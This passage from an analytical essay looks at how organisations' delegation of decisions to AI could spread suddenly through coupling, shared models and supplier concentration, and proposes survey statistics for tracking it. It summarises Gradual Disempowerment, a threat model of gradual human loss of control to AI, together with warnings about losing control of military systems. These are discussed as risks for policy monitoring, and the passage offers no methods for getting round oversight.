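The driver may change too fast for signals over time to be useful. In simulations by Clarke and colleagues, these signals worked only if the system responded at least ten times as fast as the driver changed. If capability passes all the thresholds in 14 months, organisations would have to return to normal within about six weeks of a disturbance, which seems unlikely where staff need retraining or contracts last for years. Comparing many cells at one moment is more promising, but Clarke and colleagues conjecture that it requires a scale wider than the range over which cells influence one another and narrower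 than the range over which the driver varies. The cells would also have to be alike, and different types of decision usually are not.

### Why capability does not settle delegation

A bank cannot use a system that makes the right mortgage decision only half the time, even if it can handle long tasks. The point at which an organisation delegates work to AI depends on how serious mistakes are, how easily staff can find them, who is legally liable, and how much the people now doing the work cost. These factors can change even if AI does not. A new law that lets software approve loans could make every bank switch suddenly, much as regulation put catalytic converters into every new car within a year.

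By September 2026, OpenAI had built what it calls an automated research intern, which can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's staff have early access to its most capable systems and know them well, yet they have kept the main decisions about research and deployment. This may partly reflect the systems' remaining limits, but it is also a choice about control. A survey should therefore record why each organisation did or did not switch, as well as how capable AI is.

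### How strongly do organisations influence one another?

Whether local shifts could add up to a sudden national one depends on coupling, meaning how much organisations influence each other's decisions to delegate. In the example with thresholds spread evenly over four doublings, suppose each organisation would delegate two doublings earlier if all the others already had. The sequence would then take about 7 months instead of 14. If each would delegate four doublings earlier, they would all switch together. An organisation that would otherwise wait until AI could handle 160-hour tasks would then delegate at 10-hour tasks if all the others had switched. Nobody has measured this influence, but it could arise in several ways.

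Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many organisations using the same AI models. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared algorithm can look best to each organisation and still make everyone worse off, because the organisations all make the same mistakes.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this in simulated markets, where AI agents forecast the answers to questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. For N equally good forecasters whose errors have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent forecasters that would do as well is

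N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

so ten such agents are worth only about 1.4 independent ones. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, though the difference is within the margin of error.

Using models from different suppliers may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) finds correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of three developers' models on 568 forecasting questions. By the same formula, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

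But shared errors are different from coupling. If a supplier releases a better model and a thousand organisations adopt it in the same month, the release is a shared driver. Coupling would arise if, for example, each new customer let the supplier lower its price, or if other firms' success reassured cautious managers. A regulator could stop a chain reaction caused by coupling if it delayed a few early adopters, but this would do nothing against a shared driver.

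*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) suggests that institutions can weaken the effect of a shared model. In its simulated freight market, AI agents choosing between transport companies agree strongly on the first day. Whether they keep agreeing depends on how prices, capacities and ratings respond to their choices. For instance, when a popular company runs out of capacity or raises its price, some agents have to go elsewhere.

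Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. They assess whether it is harmful or unfair, but don't examine whether it makes organisations switch at the same time.

Reliance on a few suppliers could also cause a sudden shift in the other direction. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, discusses financial firms' dependence on a few critical providers, and how easily firms could replace them, in its advice on monitoring AI (FSB, 2025). If four suppliers serve 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all organisations, the effective number of suppliers is only 3.3. The failure or withdrawal of the largest would affect 40% of organisations in one day, even if their own thresholds differ widely.

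#### Competition and mutual reinforcement

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make the broadest case for strong coupling. They argue that firms that keep strict human oversight will lose business to rivals that give AI more control, because AI may come to make faster and better decisions. Each firm that delegates adds to the pressure on the rest. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes delegation more likely and harder to reverse.

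Kulveit and colleagues extend this argument to culture and the state. As companies grow richer by replacing people with AI, they can spend more on influencing laws and public opinion in favour of further replacement. A government that raises most of its revenue from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some countries that rely on oil revenue. State support for people who have lost their wages can move the problem elsewhere, by making them dependent on a state that relies less on them.

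*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the process gradual because it needs no sudden leap in AI capability, but single firms or ministries could still shift suddenly. The paper describes a chain of plausible mechanisms and supports it with historical comparisons, such as the tobacco industry's influence on law and culture. It doesn't measure how strongly a change in the economy affects culture or the state, and it lists the location of any tipping points as an open research question.

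Some links also dampen a chain reaction. If many firms want AI at once, the price of computing may rise and discourage other firms from adopting it, much as higher interest rates and wages make firms postpone investment in Khan and Thomas's model. Firms that keep human staff may win customers who prefer to deal with people.

#### Signs that organisations switch separately

Census Bureau figures show that AI use differs widely between sectors and between large and small firms. Courts, hospitals and banks also follow different rules. These differences suggest that thresholds vary widely, which makes a national jump less likely. Coupling could still be strong, however, because coupled organisations can also differ widely before a jump.

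Researchers could test for coupling by checking what happens after one organisation switches. Competition is a likely cause if its direct competitors follow sooner than similar organisations in other markets, and the supplier is a likely cause if other customers of the same supplier follow sooner. AI releases that reach some countries months before others would help researchers tell whether organisations are influencing each other or responding to the same outside cause.

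A pause in AI progress would be an even better test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress. If capability stopped improving, organisations that respond only to capability would soon stop switching, apart from those still carrying out earlier decisions, but a chain reaction could continue.

### Which figures would be worth publishing?

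Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, and the share of popular content that AI creates. Most of these are totals. Four figures about the distribution of units would add what a total leaves out:

- the share of cells past a set level of delegation, such as 50%
- the spread between cells
- the largest recent step in any cell
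- how easily organisations could return a decision to people

The table compares the first three for two hypothetical countries with 1,000 equal cells, all starting at 20%. In Country A, every cell rises by 4 points. In Country B, 50 cells jump to 100% and the others don't change.

| Figure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| National average | 24% | 24% |
| Cells above 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Standard deviation between cells | 0 points | 17 points |
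| Largest step in any cell | 4 points | 80 points |

All three figures distinguish the countries, but they are not equally reliable in a real sample. With 25 respondents per cell, the largest rise among 1,000 unchanged cells would typically be about 37 points by chance, so the largest step means little unless it exceeds the 46-point threshold. Sampling error alone would also produce a spread of about 8 points, which statisticians would need to subtract. The share of cells above 50% is the most robust figure here, because a cell with a true share of 20% would appear above 50% only about once in 2,500 surveys. But someone has to choose the level, and cells near it will cross back and forth by chance.

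None of these three figures shows whether a switch could be undone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and have no realistic way to regain it, so temporary delegation or dependence does not count. Two countries could have the same share of switched cells even if only one still had people who could do the work.

Ease of reversal is also the hardest figure to measure. Managers can estimate how long returning to human decisions would take, but they may be too optimistic. An organisation could run a drill in which staff handle a day's cases without AI, and record the delays and mistakes. Supplier outages would provide similar evidence without planning. The FSB also considers whether a firm can change suppliers, but a bank that can easily replace one AI system with another may still be unable to work without any.

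### When a total is enough

For some purposes, national totals are the better measure. A finance ministry estimating how much income tax it will lose needs total wages, which hardly change when 0.5% of decisions jump. If organisations switch independently and can easily switch back, a local jump may be no more worrying than a firm changing its accounting software. Totals are also cheaper to collect, more precise and easier to compare over time. If coupling is so strong that most organisations approach their thresholds together, an average may even give better warning than data on a single unit.

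Totals are least useful where a few decisions matter a great deal. Decisions about launching weapons or counting votes make up a tiny share of all decisions, so almost any average would hide a change in them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of human control might go unnoticed until people have given up their authority, and suggests monitoring military systems over time. A sensible compromise would be to keep detailed records of a short list of critical decisions and survey a sample of the rest.

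Drawing up that list would be difficult even in finance, one of the most closely supervised sectors. Many financial authorities are still at an early stage of monitoring AI, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption*. They have no agreed definition of AI and struggle to assess how critical a given AI service is.

### The cost in privacy and time

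Detailed figures can expose the organisations behind them. If a cell contains two hospitals and the survey publishes their average, each can work out the other's answer. A sudden jump in a small cell may reveal a company's plans to its competitors, or show an attacker which institutions now rely on software. Publishing only the number of cells past a given level would largely prevent this, but outsiders could not check the result or see which services had changed.

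Confidentiality can severely limit such reporting. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. A statistical office or regulator could see the detailed data in confidence and publish summaries, but the public would then have to trust its judgement.

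Monthly reporting would take 25,000 organisations 50,000 hours a year if each spent ten minutes a month on the questions, compared with about 4,000 hours for a yearly survey. This is small for a national economy, but the organisations would probably need much longer than ten minutes at first, since few keep records of which decisions AI makes. Suppliers' usage logs could reduce the work, but they rarely show whether a person reviewed the output before the organisation acted on it.
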